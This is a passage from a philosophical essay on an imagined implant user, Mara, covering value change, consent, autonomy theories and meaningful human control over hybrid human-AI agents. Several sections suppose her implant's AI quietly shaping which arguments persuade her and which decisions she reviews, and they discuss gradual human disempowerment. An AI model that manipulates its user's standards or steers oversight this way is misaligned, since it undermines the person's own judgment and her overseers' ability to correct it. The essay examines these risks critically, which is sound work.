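If she is uncertain, with an 80% chance that she will rate her new life at 90 and a 20% chance that she will rate it at 10, her expected future rating is 74. Her future self would then need a weight of more than about 0.59.

The later Mara's opinion of refusal is left out of the calculation, because each self rates only the life it belongs to. Pettigrew defends this by comparing two meals. In the first, he takes a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and is then served the sorbet. In the second, he takes a pill that makes him hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and is then served the chocolate. He would end the first meal wishing he had the chocolate, but the first meal is obviously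 better.

### Who sets the weights

The self who makes the decision also sets the weights. Pettigrew thinks people should normally give every self some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent. They may owe more weight to a past self who made sacrifices for them, and may give less to a future self whose values are far from their own. Mara could set the weight at 0.3 and refuse, or at 0.5 and accept, and either choice would satisfy the formula.

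Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the formula therefore offers limited practical guidance. One of the book's examples is Fernando, who can irrevocably promise a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should make the promise, partly because his values in retirement will be so far from his present ones. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who is selfish now and will be generous later. By the same reasoning, she should commit her generous later self to paying for portraits. One could give extra weight to morally better values, but someone would then have to judge which values are better before using the formula.

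The formula also favors an implant more strongly the more enthusiastic it makes its user. If the later Mara would rate her life at 1,040 instead of 90, the formula would favor the implant even if her future self had a weight of just over 2%. Pettigrew answers that more extreme values are more distant and so deserve less weight. But that protects Mara only if she cuts the weight at least as fast as the enthusiasm grows, and the formula does not require her to. Weighting every year of her life equally would not protect her either. If her past selves shared her present ratings, the formula would favor the original implant whenever more than 40% of her life was still ahead of her.

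### Whether two selves can use one scale

This assumes that the later Mara's 90 and the present Mara's 60 are on the same scale. One can measure how much a person values an outcome by finding a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that she thinks is exactly as good. But the numbers assigned to the best and worst outcomes are arbitrary, like the numbers Celsius and Fahrenheit assign to the freezing and boiling points of water, and averaging readings from different scales is meaningless.

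One solution is to score each self's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1. Pettigrew rejects it because a person would then raise the value of his lemon ice cream by imagining worse tortures. An enhanced Mara might have the opposite problem. If she could imagine far better lives than she can now, everything she already had would score lower.

Pettigrew prefers to match intervals. After the operation, Mara might judge that her opinion of her new life had risen by as much as the difference in value she used to see between two other possible lives. Two such comparisons fix the scale. But she would have to remember how strongly she used to feel, and the implant might have affected that memory. To use the method before deciding, she would also have to predict the comparisons, and a mistake could easily reverse the result. If her later 90 was worth only 65 on her present scale, her future self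 would need a weight of more than 0.8.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul doubts that such comparisons are meaningful and objects that the proposal treats Mara's future selves as if they were other people.

### Approval that the implant produced

The clinic might skip the calculation and tell Mara that nearly everybody is glad afterwards. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. On their test, a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, when fully informed and thinking clearly.

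Paul and Sunstein later raised the problem that a nudge can change the values people use to judge it. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, illustrates this with a man who prefers to stay childless. The government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, but only because it led to the values he now judges by. His gladness shows that his new life suits his new values, but not that he had a good reason to acquire them. Users' approval of an implant could mislead in the same way, since an implant that did nothing except make people approve of it would satisfy all of them.

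Fekete (2026), writing from inside the neurotechnology industry, makes the same point in *Yes, we can! But should we?* Someone who sought relief from distress might end up content but indifferent to things they once loved. Their contentment is part of what has to be judged, "not an independent audit of it". Fekete does not give the earlier self an absolute veto either, since that would rule out changes people deliberately seek.

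*Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research in which people valued an option more after they had chosen it, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. If Mara hesitated for months before the operation, some of her later approval might come simply from having chosen it.

Asking people both before and after is better, but Pettigrew shows that it can still fail. Suppose a man rates becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. If he adopts, he will rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood both times, so he would approve of a nudge toward adopting whenever anyone asked him. Yet the nudge would take him from a life he rates at 120 to one he rates at 12.

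Pettigrew's alternative test also evaluates the nudge both before and after, but using the weighted averages instead of the person's values at the time. If this man gives his present self three-quarters of the weight and his future self a quarter, parenthood scores 99 and childlessness 120, so the nudge fails the test.

The test is less reassuring in the case of the man who comes to love his child. Pettigrew supposes that the man rates parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12 at first, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 against 12, so the nudge passes although he does not currently want children. Any weight above about 3% on his future self would be enough. The test gives less weight to the approval that the nudge produced, but still counts it in the nudge's favour. Pettigrew accepts the verdict but stresses that a government would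 first have to find out what weights the man would choose, which is difficult.

Mara can't avoid the problem by asking what she would want if she were fully informed, reasoning well and under no pressure. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people who choose those conditions are already expressing preferences about how their preferences should form, so Mara would still be relying on her own views about how she should change.

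This makes some changes of values much easier to consent to than others. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, is serious about everything and wishes he cared a little more about fun, so he considers spending more time with a friend who gets the balance right. He already wants the values he would acquire. Similarly, if Mara already wished that she loved abstract work more, she would have a reason to get the implant that did not depend on what she would think afterwards. She would lack that reason if she only wanted to think faster and accepted the change in what she loves as a side effect.

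### Steps, trials, advance instructions and advocates

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that people could rationally make decisions that would change their values. She thought they could still decide reasonably, by making the change less drastic and keeping the option to reverse it. For example, a couple might live together before they marry.

Mara could likewise start the implant on a weak setting and increase it every month, learning things at each step that she could not have known in advance. But, as with drift, approving each step would not protect her from the total change, so she would also need a monthly comparison with how she was at the start, preferably by someone else.

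A trial period answers Paul's first difficulty well, because Mara finds out what the implant is like. But it matters which values she uses to make the final decision. If the clinic asks her while the implant is on, any approval she gives will be a product of the implant. It would be better for the trial to end automatically after three months, and for the clinic to ask only once the effects had faded. She would then be judging by something close to her old values, with memories of both lives. Those memories might be incomplete, since she might need the implant to understand what she had been thinking about. And if the new values lasted after the implant was off, the trial would have failed to let her judge by her old ones.

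Alternatively, she could sign an advance instruction telling surgeons to remove the implant if she stops visiting her brother, much as Parfit's Russian signed away his land. People already write advance directives for their care in case they develop dementia. Lyreskog and McKeown report Emily Walsh's argument that such directives should carry little or no weight, because dementia is itself transformative and the person writing one cannot grasp what life with dementia will be like.

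Mara's instruction would be even harder to enforce, because the later Mara would be articulate and competent, and surgeons would have to operate on her against her will. Fekete holds that nobody may continue an intervention against the person's refusal. If a person may refuse to keep an implant, it would be odd to override her refusal to have it removed. The instruction still has some value, since people can bind their later selves, as they do when they take out a mortgage, but that kind of commitment doesn't authorise brain surgery on someone against her will.

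Lyreskog and McKeown recommend that a larger network of people support anyone deciding on a transformative enhancement, and point to family-planning groups and shared decision-making in dementia care as models. Mara could appoint an advocate, whose judgement the implant would not alter, to keep her original statement of what she values and raise it with her after every step. Her brother knows her best, but he has too much at stake, so someone independent would be a better choice. An advocate with the power to order the implant's removal would face the same objection as the advance instruction. A power to delay the next upgrade is easier to defend because it leaves Mara as she is.

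These arrangements differ most if the changed Mara no longer wants to go back.

| Arrangement | What happens if she does not want to go back |
|---|---|
| Small steps | Fails if she alone decides when to stop. |
| Trial that continues unless she ends it | Fails, because she lets it continue. |
| Trial that ends automatically | Can still work, if the effects fade when the implant is off. |
| Reversal on request | Fails, because she never asks. |
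| Advance instruction to remove the implant | Still stands, but surgeons would have to override her. |
| Outside advocate | Can still object, and can delay further upgrades if she granted that power beforehand. |

An automatic ending works best if the implant switches off unless the clinic renews it. Mara would then have consented to three months, and nobody would have to operate on her to hold her to that. On the last day she might still feel that the clinic was taking away something she had come to love. She might also have become clever enough to stop the implant from switching off.

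## When a decision made by a person and an AI is the person's own

Mara could consent to every change in her mind and still make a later decision that was not really hers. Suppose she has had the AI component of her implant for ten years, and it suggests that she leave her job. It points out that she has enough savings to live on for four years, sleeps badly before every working day, and has often said she wants to travel with her brother while he is well enough. All of this is true. She thinks it over for a month, agrees and resigns.

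Over the ten years, the AI has also learned which kinds of argument she acts on and given her more of them. She used to worry about letting her colleagues down, but now she tends to dismiss any argument without figures. The AI's case for leaving includes plenty of figures.

Mara's feeling that she made the decision doesn't settle whether she did, since people can feel that they made movements a machine produced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), theories of autonomy usually require competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the person's desires are in some sense her own. Mara is competent, so the dispute is mainly about authenticity. An account of everyday autonomy also has to count most adults as autonomous, because we use the idea to decide whose choices others may override.

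### Endorsing the desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the example of an addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug, but he wants not to be moved by that desire. On Frankfurt's theory, people act autonomously when they wholeheartedly want to be moved by the desire they act on. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* applies the example to impulses that brain stimulation can cause. Two days after his operation, a 64-year-old man attacked staff and relatives and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. If he wanted not to be moved by these urges, he was in the same position as the addict.

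Mara's resignation passes easily. She wants to leave, and she is glad that this desire moves her.

One objection is that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. If it only means admitting that the desire is there, the addict identifies with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, people are not autonomous when they act on faults they dislike in themselves, such as a short temper, yet we hold them responsible for those acts. There is also a regress: if a higher desire must back a desire to make it Mara's own, the higher desire seems to need backing too.

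Frankfurt later said it was enough for a person to be satisfied with her motives, with no "restlessness or resistance", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. This stops the regress, but it makes the problem in Mara's case worse. If the AI shaped her higher-order desires as well, her endorsement is not an independent check on its influence. She would feel less restlessness the more thoroughly the AI had shaped her, so she would meet Frankfurt's condition more clearly.

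### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrated this problem with two imagined academics. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who formed her values herself. Beth has other priorities until her dean hires psychologists who brainwash her overnight, replacing the values that competed with work with Ann's. In *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*'s version, both women fully endorse their way of life on critical reflection. If endorsement were enough for autonomy, Beth would be as autonomous as Ann. Frankfurt was willing to accept that, because he thought it made no difference how people came to have the desires they identify with. Mele concluded that a person's autonomy depends partly on how they acquired their values.

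Mara falls somewhere between the two women. She could have rejected any of the arguments her AI gave her, and she assessed each one, but she never assessed her growing taste for arguments with figures. Mele and others object to influences that bypass a person's capacity to assess her own values, and the AI's influence partly bypassed Mara's. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that many everyday influences probably do the same. Mele and the others do not have to say that every such influence removes responsibility.

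Mara's parents also shaped what she finds persuasive, long before she could object. Someone could use this to defend the AI:

1. If standards that other people gave Mara without her agreement are not her own, the standards she got from her upbringing are not her own either.
2. Everyone's first standards come from their upbringing.
3. So either nobody's standards are their own, or Mara's can be her own even though the AI shaped them.

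This is a good argument against anyone who objects only that the influence came from outside. But a young child has few settled values for her parents to replace, whereas Beth already had her own, and Mara once cared about her colleagues. A decent upbringing also gives a child the means to question it later, and teachers and friends will often contradict her parents. These differences are a matter of degree, since some parents raise children in closed sects and some adults choose to let others reshape them. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who values self-direction but joins the police, knowing that recruits usually become more conformist.

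Philosophers also disagree about why brainwashed people seem unfree. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada contrasts the explanation that they lack ultimate control over their actions with the explanation that manipulation has damaged their capacities. If freedom requires ultimate control, Mara may be unfree, but so may everyone whose character has outside causes. Damage is easier to check. A friend could test whether Mara can still tell good arguments from bad ones when none of them contain figures. If she now rejects all such arguments, the AI has narrowed her judgment, whatever its maker intended.

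### Accepting how the desire arose

According to the philosopher John Christman, a desire is, roughly, a person's own if she would not reject it after considering how it arose, provided that nothing distorts her reflection. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) explain in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* that theories like Christman's are called "externalist" because looking inward at one's present desires is not enough to determine whether they are one's own.

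His verdict on Mara depends on how she would react to the AI's records. She might say that a good friend also learns how to talk to her. But if she discovered that the AI had stopped mentioning her colleagues in its third year, and felt that it had trained her, the decision would not be her own, even if leaving was good for her.

This is better than asking whether she is glad of the result. The man whom the government nudged into adopting could love his child and still resent the nudge. But in another version of that story, Pettigrew has the government use subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, and the man is happy about it even after learning how it was done. He passes Christman's test unless love for his child counts as a distortion, and it would be odd to call it one. Mara has a similar problem, because she would judge the AI's methods by standards that those methods gave her, probably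 by asking to see figures.

### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which philosophers also apply to autonomy, sets conditions on the process that leads to an action. A person using this process must be able to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and there must be at least some possible situation in which she would act differently because she had a good reason to. She must also have come to see the process as her own and accept that others may hold her responsible for what it produces.

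Suppose Mara's savings would have lasted only four months, or her brother had said he hated travelling. If she would then have stayed in her job, she was probably responding to reasons, but not if she would have resigned anyway because the AI suggested it.

This test is harder to apply to a hybrid agent. If Mara had had only four months of savings, the AI might never have suggested leaving, and she would have stayed. Together they respond to her finances, but she might respond only to the AI. To find out, somebody would have to make the AI give her a bad argument and see whether she noticed.

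Beth also responds to reasons, since she would stop writing if her office caught fire. Fischer and Ravizza try to exclude cases like hers by requiring that people take responsibility for the process, but critics reply that brainwashers could instil that attitude too. The AI also changed how much weight Mara gives each reason, and the theory doesn't determine how much she should give them. She could leave for her brother's sake or stay for her colleagues', and she would be responding to reasons either way.

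### Being able to refuse

Relational theories of autonomy concern people's relationships to whatever influences them. According to some, such as Marina Oshana's, people are not autonomous if others have too much power over them, even if they accepted that power willingly. Paul Benson emphasises self-trust, meaning that people must be able to trust their own capacity to make decisions and answer for them.

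It would matter whether Mara could turn the AI off for a month, get a second opinion, or explain her resignation to her brother without its help. Her dependence on the AI's maker would matter too. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) notes that patients can stop taking a drug or ignore a therapist's advice at any time, but largely depend on a doctor to adjust a brain stimulator. Relying on an AI may also weaken self-trust. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) cites evidence that people feel less agency when they see an AI as having more, even if their actual control is unchanged.

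A theory that requires independence from others' power might deny that a nun who freely vows obedience is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such theories could count people as autonomous only if they live in ways the theorist finds acceptable. Defenders reply that a completely neutral theory could not explain why people value autonomy. Mara's case also presents the opposite difficulty. She might be fully able to refuse the AI but never want to, because of what it has taught her to find persuasive.

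The theories give different verdicts if we change one detail of her story at a time.

| Change to the story | Theory that then counts against the resignation being hers |
|---|---|
| She resigns but wishes that her desire to leave did not move her. | Frankfurt's |
| She learns how the AI changed her taste in arguments, and rejects the desire it produced. | Christman's |
| She would have resigned whatever her savings were and whatever her brother wanted. | Fischer and Ravizza's |
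| The maker would switch off her implant if she refused. | Relational theories such as Oshana's |

If none of these is true, she may pass all four tests even though the AI chose most of the arguments that persuaded her. The best further check would be to turn the AI off and have someone it did not choose argue that she should stay, appealing to what she used to care about. If the argument moved her and she still wanted to leave, there would be little reason to attribute the decision to anyone else. Her agreement would be much weaker evidence that the decision was her own if she could no longer see why anyone would worry about colleagues.

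### Whose endorsement counts

A person's values can also change so much that it is unclear when she must endorse them for her decisions to be autonomous. Pettigrew points out that if endorsing them at the time of acting is enough, an addict can count as autonomous. If people must endorse their values beforehand, many adoptive parents are not autonomous, because they did not endorse their new priorities before they had the child. Mara at 40 loved her job and would not have endorsed the values that led her to resign at 50. Higher-order desires do not resolve the problem, since they often change along with a person's other desires.

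He also asks whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each of her successive selves. Suppose that at 40 Mara told the AI never to help her resign until she had considered it for a year. When she is 50, the rule makes her later self less free, but it might also help the whole person carry out a plan for her life.

Pettigrew says he has no solutions to offer. His formula for weighing past and future selves would not solve the problem, because it recommends an option, and Mara could take that option without making the choice herself.

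### A patient who was competent only when less stimulated

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a real case of this problem in the Netherlands. A 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease had received a brain stimulator three years earlier. When stimulation was strong enough for him to move fairly well, he was manic, ran up serious debts and could not make competent decisions. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight returned but he was bedridden, and no setting in between worked. They judged him competent when he was not being stimulated, and in that state he chose to receive stimulation and live in a psychiatric ward rather than keep a clear mind in a nursing home. The doctors then had him legally committed, as he wished.

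The philosopher Walter Glannon saw a paradox in the man's choice, because he had autonomously chosen to lose his autonomy. Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt authentic only in the stimulated state. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) objects that this is speculation without the patient's own testimony.

As far as is known, only the man's competence changed with the settings, so his doctors could follow the wishes he expressed when competent. That would not have worked if he had been competent in both states and wanted opposite things. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* raises a similar worry that stimulation might change patients' values and so produce their wish to continue treatment. It quotes an interview study in which one patient could not accept even a magic cure for anorexia,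 "because it was my identity".

The same paper separates interventions that increase a person's control from those that change their desires. Strengthening a patient's control over compulsive dieting leaves her free to decide whether to use that control. Making food more pleasant could give her desires that conflict with her own judgment. Similarly, if Mara wants to stop reading work emails at midnight, an AI that helps her do so would threaten her autonomy less than one that makes her job seem dull.

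### Implant users who felt more, or less, themselves

In *Becoming more oneself?*, De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people who were receiving brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less herself. These numbers don't show how common each experience is, because the researchers deliberately chose a varied group.

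A man identified as Adrian estimated that he had lost 95% of his compulsions. He became more open and spontaneous, and his taste in music moved from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. His wife feels that "this is not the man I married". Adrian believes he is now the man he would have been if the disorder had not begun when he was 13, but neither of them can check this, because he had no earlier adult life without the disorder to compare with.

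De Haan and colleagues warn that stimulation may also impair the reflection patients need to judge themselves. In a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease, relatives reported that patients had become less thoughtful and more impulsive after surgery, but the patients did not. Relatives can be wrong too, especially if the change has made their own lives harder.

Adrian does well on both Frankfurt's and Christman's tests, since he welcomes the changes and knows that electrodes helped to cause them. Mara knows much less about what changed her. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) distinguishes the authenticity of someone's traits from that of their values. One could then regard Adrian's new taste in music as unimportant and ask whether his present values fit with his earlier ones.

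The closest real case to Mara's is a trial of AI implants that only gave advice. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six Australians with epilepsy whose implants learned to predict their seizures and warned them through a handheld device. Four felt more confident or more in control, and a fifth ignored the warnings. One of the four said, "with this device I found myself", and felt that nothing could stop her. The sixth patient had never thought of herself as an epileptic. Her device was always beeping and showing red, and she became depressed and felt that she "had no control".

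The device never acted for these patients, so information alone can greatly change how people see themselves as decision-makers. But Gilbert and colleagues caution that such accounts cannot show whether the patients saw themselves accurately. Seeing a machine as part of oneself also does not always cause distress. *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* describes a patient who happily called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted he was a person.

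### What a duty of loyalty could not fix

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that AI in brain devices be treated as a fiduciary, which must put its client's interests first, with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. They argue that users need this protection even more than patients or lawyers' clients do, because users cannot observe how the system interprets their brain signals. Privacy laws mostly limit who can see data and do little about an AI that gradually changes its user. The proposal relies partly on a "guardian model" within the system, backed by legislation and outside oversight.

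Suppose a recruitment company paid the maker of Mara's AI for every user who changed jobs. A duty of loyalty would improve Mara's position by forbidding the maker from letting that payment influence the AI's advice and by allowing her to sue if it did.

Even a perfectly loyal AI could have shaped what she finds persuasive. It might have chosen arguments with figures because they helped her make decisions she was happy with. She would also have trusted it more, so she would have questioned it less.

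A fiduciary also needs to know what its client's interests are. Lawyers usually take their clients' aims as given, but Mara's AI helped to form hers, so it could fulfil its duty by serving aims it had shaped. If it instead served her interests regardless of what she wanted, it might secretly steer her out of a job that was ruining her health, which would be loyal but would make the decision even less her own.

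The duty would also be hard to enforce. Mara can't sue over an influence she never notices, so someone else would have to inspect the AI's records. Richter adds that responsibility remains with people, because nobody can hold the device responsible.

The law could also protect Mara's ability to object. Richter would let a brain device choose means, and even some goals, as long as the user can understand, assess, challenge or interrupt what it does. But he thinks nobody can delegate recognising a principle as their own reason for acting. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, some researchers suggest letting patients reject an upcoming change in stimulation, and the paper adds that patients could name a close caregiver to help them adjust it. The law could likewise require Mara's AI to tell her, and someone she trusts, before it stops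 using a whole class of arguments. She might approve the change without much thought, but her brother could ask why the AI would no longer mention her colleagues.

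## Whether human control survives when most of the thinking is artificial

Mara had a month to think about resigning. Once artificial circuits do most of her thinking, she may make thousands of decisions a day, and the part of her brain that is still alive will have no time to consider most of them. People might still say that a human is in control, but they could mean any of four things:

1. The biological component can stop an action.
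2. The biological component changes what the hybrid agent does.
3. What the hybrid agent does follows the biological component's values.
4. The hybrid agent as a whole counts as human.

Each claim can be true when the other three are false. In the first three cases below, we assume that the hybrid as a whole does not count as human.

| Claim | A case in which only this claim is true |
|---|---|
| It can stop an action | Mara's living tissue has a working off switch but never uses it. The AI serves its maker's interests, and she sees nothing wrong. |
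| It changes outcomes | Mara can't stop the AI. When two options score equally, the AI uses random electrical noise from her living tissue to choose between them. |
| Outcomes follow its values | The AI learned Mara's priorities years ago and still acts on them, but its connection to her living tissue has failed. Her priorities happen not to have changed. |
| The whole counts as human | The living tissue only keeps her breathing and has no values. Everyone accepts the rest, which surgeons installed gradually, as Mara. |

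Someone who thinks Mara survives gradual replacement may not mind if her living tissue does little of the thinking, since exact duplicates of her old circuits would carry her values as well as the originals did. But engineers may have trained the AI component separately from her and for other purposes, and calling the whole agent human doesn't show whose values prevail in it.

The third claim comes closest to what most people want from control, but it isn't quite enough. In the case with the failed connection, the AI would carry on as before even if Mara changed her mind. For her to be in control, the outcomes also have to change when her values do.

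### Five changes in 10,000 decisions

Suppose the hybrid makes 10,000 decisions a day. The biological component reviews 100 of them and changes 5, so it directly alters 0.05%. Working harder would not help much, because at a minute per decision, Mara could review fewer than 10% of them even if she did nothing else for 16 hours.

The figure of 0.05% could mean that Mara has almost complete control or almost none, depending partly on how the AI picks the 100 decisions it sends her. If it picks at random, she would presumably have changed about 5% of the other 9,900 too, so about 495 decisions a day go against her wishes without her noticing. The rest may be fine if the AI sends her the cases it is least sure about and judges its own uncertainty well, but they could be much worse if it sends her the cases it predicts she will approve. The figure also counts every decision equally, although one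 of her five changes might stop the sale of her brother's home while the other four correct the wording of emails.

Mara has far more influence if she sets the standards that the AI follows. Suppose one standard, that work must never displace a visit to her brother, affects 2,000 decisions a day. By revising it, she could change many of those decisions the next day without reviewing any of them. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* bases control less on how much a person intervenes than on whether the system's behaviour varies with that person's reasons. People already run companies and governments in a similar way, delegating most decisions but keeping ways to change the objectives and rules, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

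This kind of control fails if the AI also shapes the standards:

1. The AI chooses which 100 decisions Mara sees.
2. It mostly shows her visits that went badly, because those are the ones she responds to.
3. She concludes that her visits do little good, and loosens the rule.
4. The AI follows the new rule faithfully and uses it to choose what to show her next.

Mara set the standard, she can revise it, and the AI obeys it. After enough rounds, though, the standard may reflect the AI's choice of cases more than anything she cared about. Some of the 100 cases should therefore come from a random draw that the AI can't influence.

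*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often people now hand such judgments to AI. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could lead people to believe something false, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some people asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's messages word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

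In a separate set of rated conversations, users approved more often than average of those with moderate or severe potential for harm. Training an AI to win approval could therefore make the problem worse. But the researchers saw only single conversations and mostly measured potential harm, so they can't tell how often an AI changes someone's standards over several years.

### Tracking and tracing

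The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics wanted more than an operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility to give the phrase a definite meaning. They set two necessary conditions:

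- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing:** At least one person who helps to design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person also understands that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

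They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It was usually right, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. Mara's AI might similarly seem to care for her brother because it clears her diary whenever a hospital writes to her. But if it was only responding to emails marked "urgent", it would do nothing when he was miserable at home.

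Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Suppose the engineers know that the AI often misreads sarcasm, but they assume Mara will check its work. Mara accepts responsibility for what it does, but thinks it understands her brother's jokes. Nobody both knows about the flaw and accepts responsibility, so nobody meets the whole condition.

Neither condition requires a person to decide just before each action, so even the 9,900 decisions that Mara never reviews could be under meaningful human control. That control might not be hers, however, because a system can meet the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers. To protect Mara's control in particular, somebody would have to specify that the system must respond to her own reasons. A system can also be under control while serving bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander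 who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack.

Tracing is also hard to apply to a hybrid agent. If the AI component counts as part of Mara, the hybrid might understand itself perfectly while her living brain understands very little. If only the living brain counts, it may need the AI's help to understand the AI, and that help may be biased. Her best chance to understand it may come before the operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar duty for pilots, who should check, before depending on a cockpit, that it will let them do what they ought to do. If Mara skipped that check, she might be responsible for what followed even though she could no longer prevent it.

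### Putting another brain in her place

A thought experiment with invented numbers can help separate these kinds of influence, though nobody could carry it out today. Suppose technicians could disconnect Mara's living brain tissue and connect that of Ines, a stranger who loves sailing and has no brother. They put the hybrid through the same day's 10,000 decisions and count how many come out differently. They also run the day twice with Mara, because some decisions would vary even without the swap.

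| Comparison | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|
| Mara on two runs | 200 |
| Mara and Ines, both using Mara's standards | 230 |
| Mara and Ines, each using her own standards | 4,200 |
| Mara and Ines, each using her own standards, after ten years with the AI | 250 |

With Mara's standards in place, changing the brain affects only about 30 decisions beyond the ordinary variation, so the living tissue contributes little from moment to moment. But about 4,000 more decisions differ when each woman sets her own standards. If those differences fit what each woman cares about, and are not just the effect of electrical noise, Mara has a great deal of control, even though she would seem to have lost it judging by the first result alone.

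The last result would be worrying because two women who once had little in common would now be living almost identically, which suggests that the AI had shaped them both. They might instead have learned the same sensible things, such as going to bed earlier, so the technicians would have to check which decisions had converged. It would be harmless if both women took the fastest route to work, but much harder to explain if they both gave their families the same amount of time.

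Researchers could try a rough version without surgery by letting different people set the standards for copies of one AI and comparing the results after a day and after a year. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. That would help identify people who accept everything the AI suggests, but someone whose AI had learned her values well would also rarely disagree with it.

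### A larger person or a passive approver

Some people might say that Mara cannot lose control to her AI component because it is part of her. Zhao's claim that a closely coupled AI can become part of someone's thinking could support this view, and Gutoreva and colleagues come close to it. They argue that engineers can no longer make AI safe only by constraining it from outside, because it already takes part in people's attention and reasoning. They want the person and the AI to regulate each other, with the person keeping responsibility for goals and values.

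But a part of a person can act against that person's values. Tics and addicts' cravings, for example, come from people's own brains. So even if the AI component is as much a part of Mara as her living tissue, her values may not govern it. Gutoreva and colleagues themselves warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over judgment without reflection, and of a "hollowed mind" that still looks productive. Their view is therefore best taken as a goal for designers, which the AI may not meet even if it is part of Mara.

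*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person could gradually give up control to an AI. She first lets it handle her schedule, then draft her emails, and finally suggest her goals and manage her professional relationships to achieve them. She becomes a "passive approver" of plans that the AI started. The paper also describes how people might have to confirm their identity for so many AI agents that they stop looking at what they are authorising.

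This scenario is plausible, though it is not a finding. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that people tend to accept what automated systems propose, and often lack the time or information to do anything else. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor may be ineffective if the system works far faster than any human can.

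Mara may still have some control even if she approves every plan. If the AI can predict that she would reject any plan to put her brother in a care home, it may never propose one, so her veto affects every plan it makes even though she never uses it. If she would approve anything, her veto has no effect. She would approve 100% of plans in both cases, but her doctors could tell them apart by occasionally giving her a plan that broke her own standards and seeing whether she refused it.

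Mara could also lose some skills without losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who rely on satellite navigation can no longer steer by the stars, but this does not disempower them. It would matter much more if Mara lost the ability to tell when her brother needed her.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if every augmented person controlled their own AI, humanity could lose control of its future. *human empowerment in an ai society* treats these as separate kinds of disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the second could happen without any AI seizing power:

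1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
2. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, the systems need people less.
3. Organisations that keep humans closely involved lose out to those that don't.
4. The systems therefore drift away from what people want, even if each AI follows its instructions.

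The need for human work gives people influence. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. Governments funded by oil have less reason to, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by taxes on AI profits. Such a government could give everyone an income, but people would then depend on its goodwill.

Sharma and colleagues think that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. In that first stage, if Mara spends 100 minutes a day reviewing decisions and a rival spends 10, employers may prefer the rival, even if his work reflects his values less. Mara might happily keep reviewing if everybody did, but she could lose work if she were the only one. Eventually, her living brain might add nothing that employers wanted, and they would then have a reason to hire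 the AI without her. Augmentation therefore protects human influence only while the human part contributes something valuable or is required by law.

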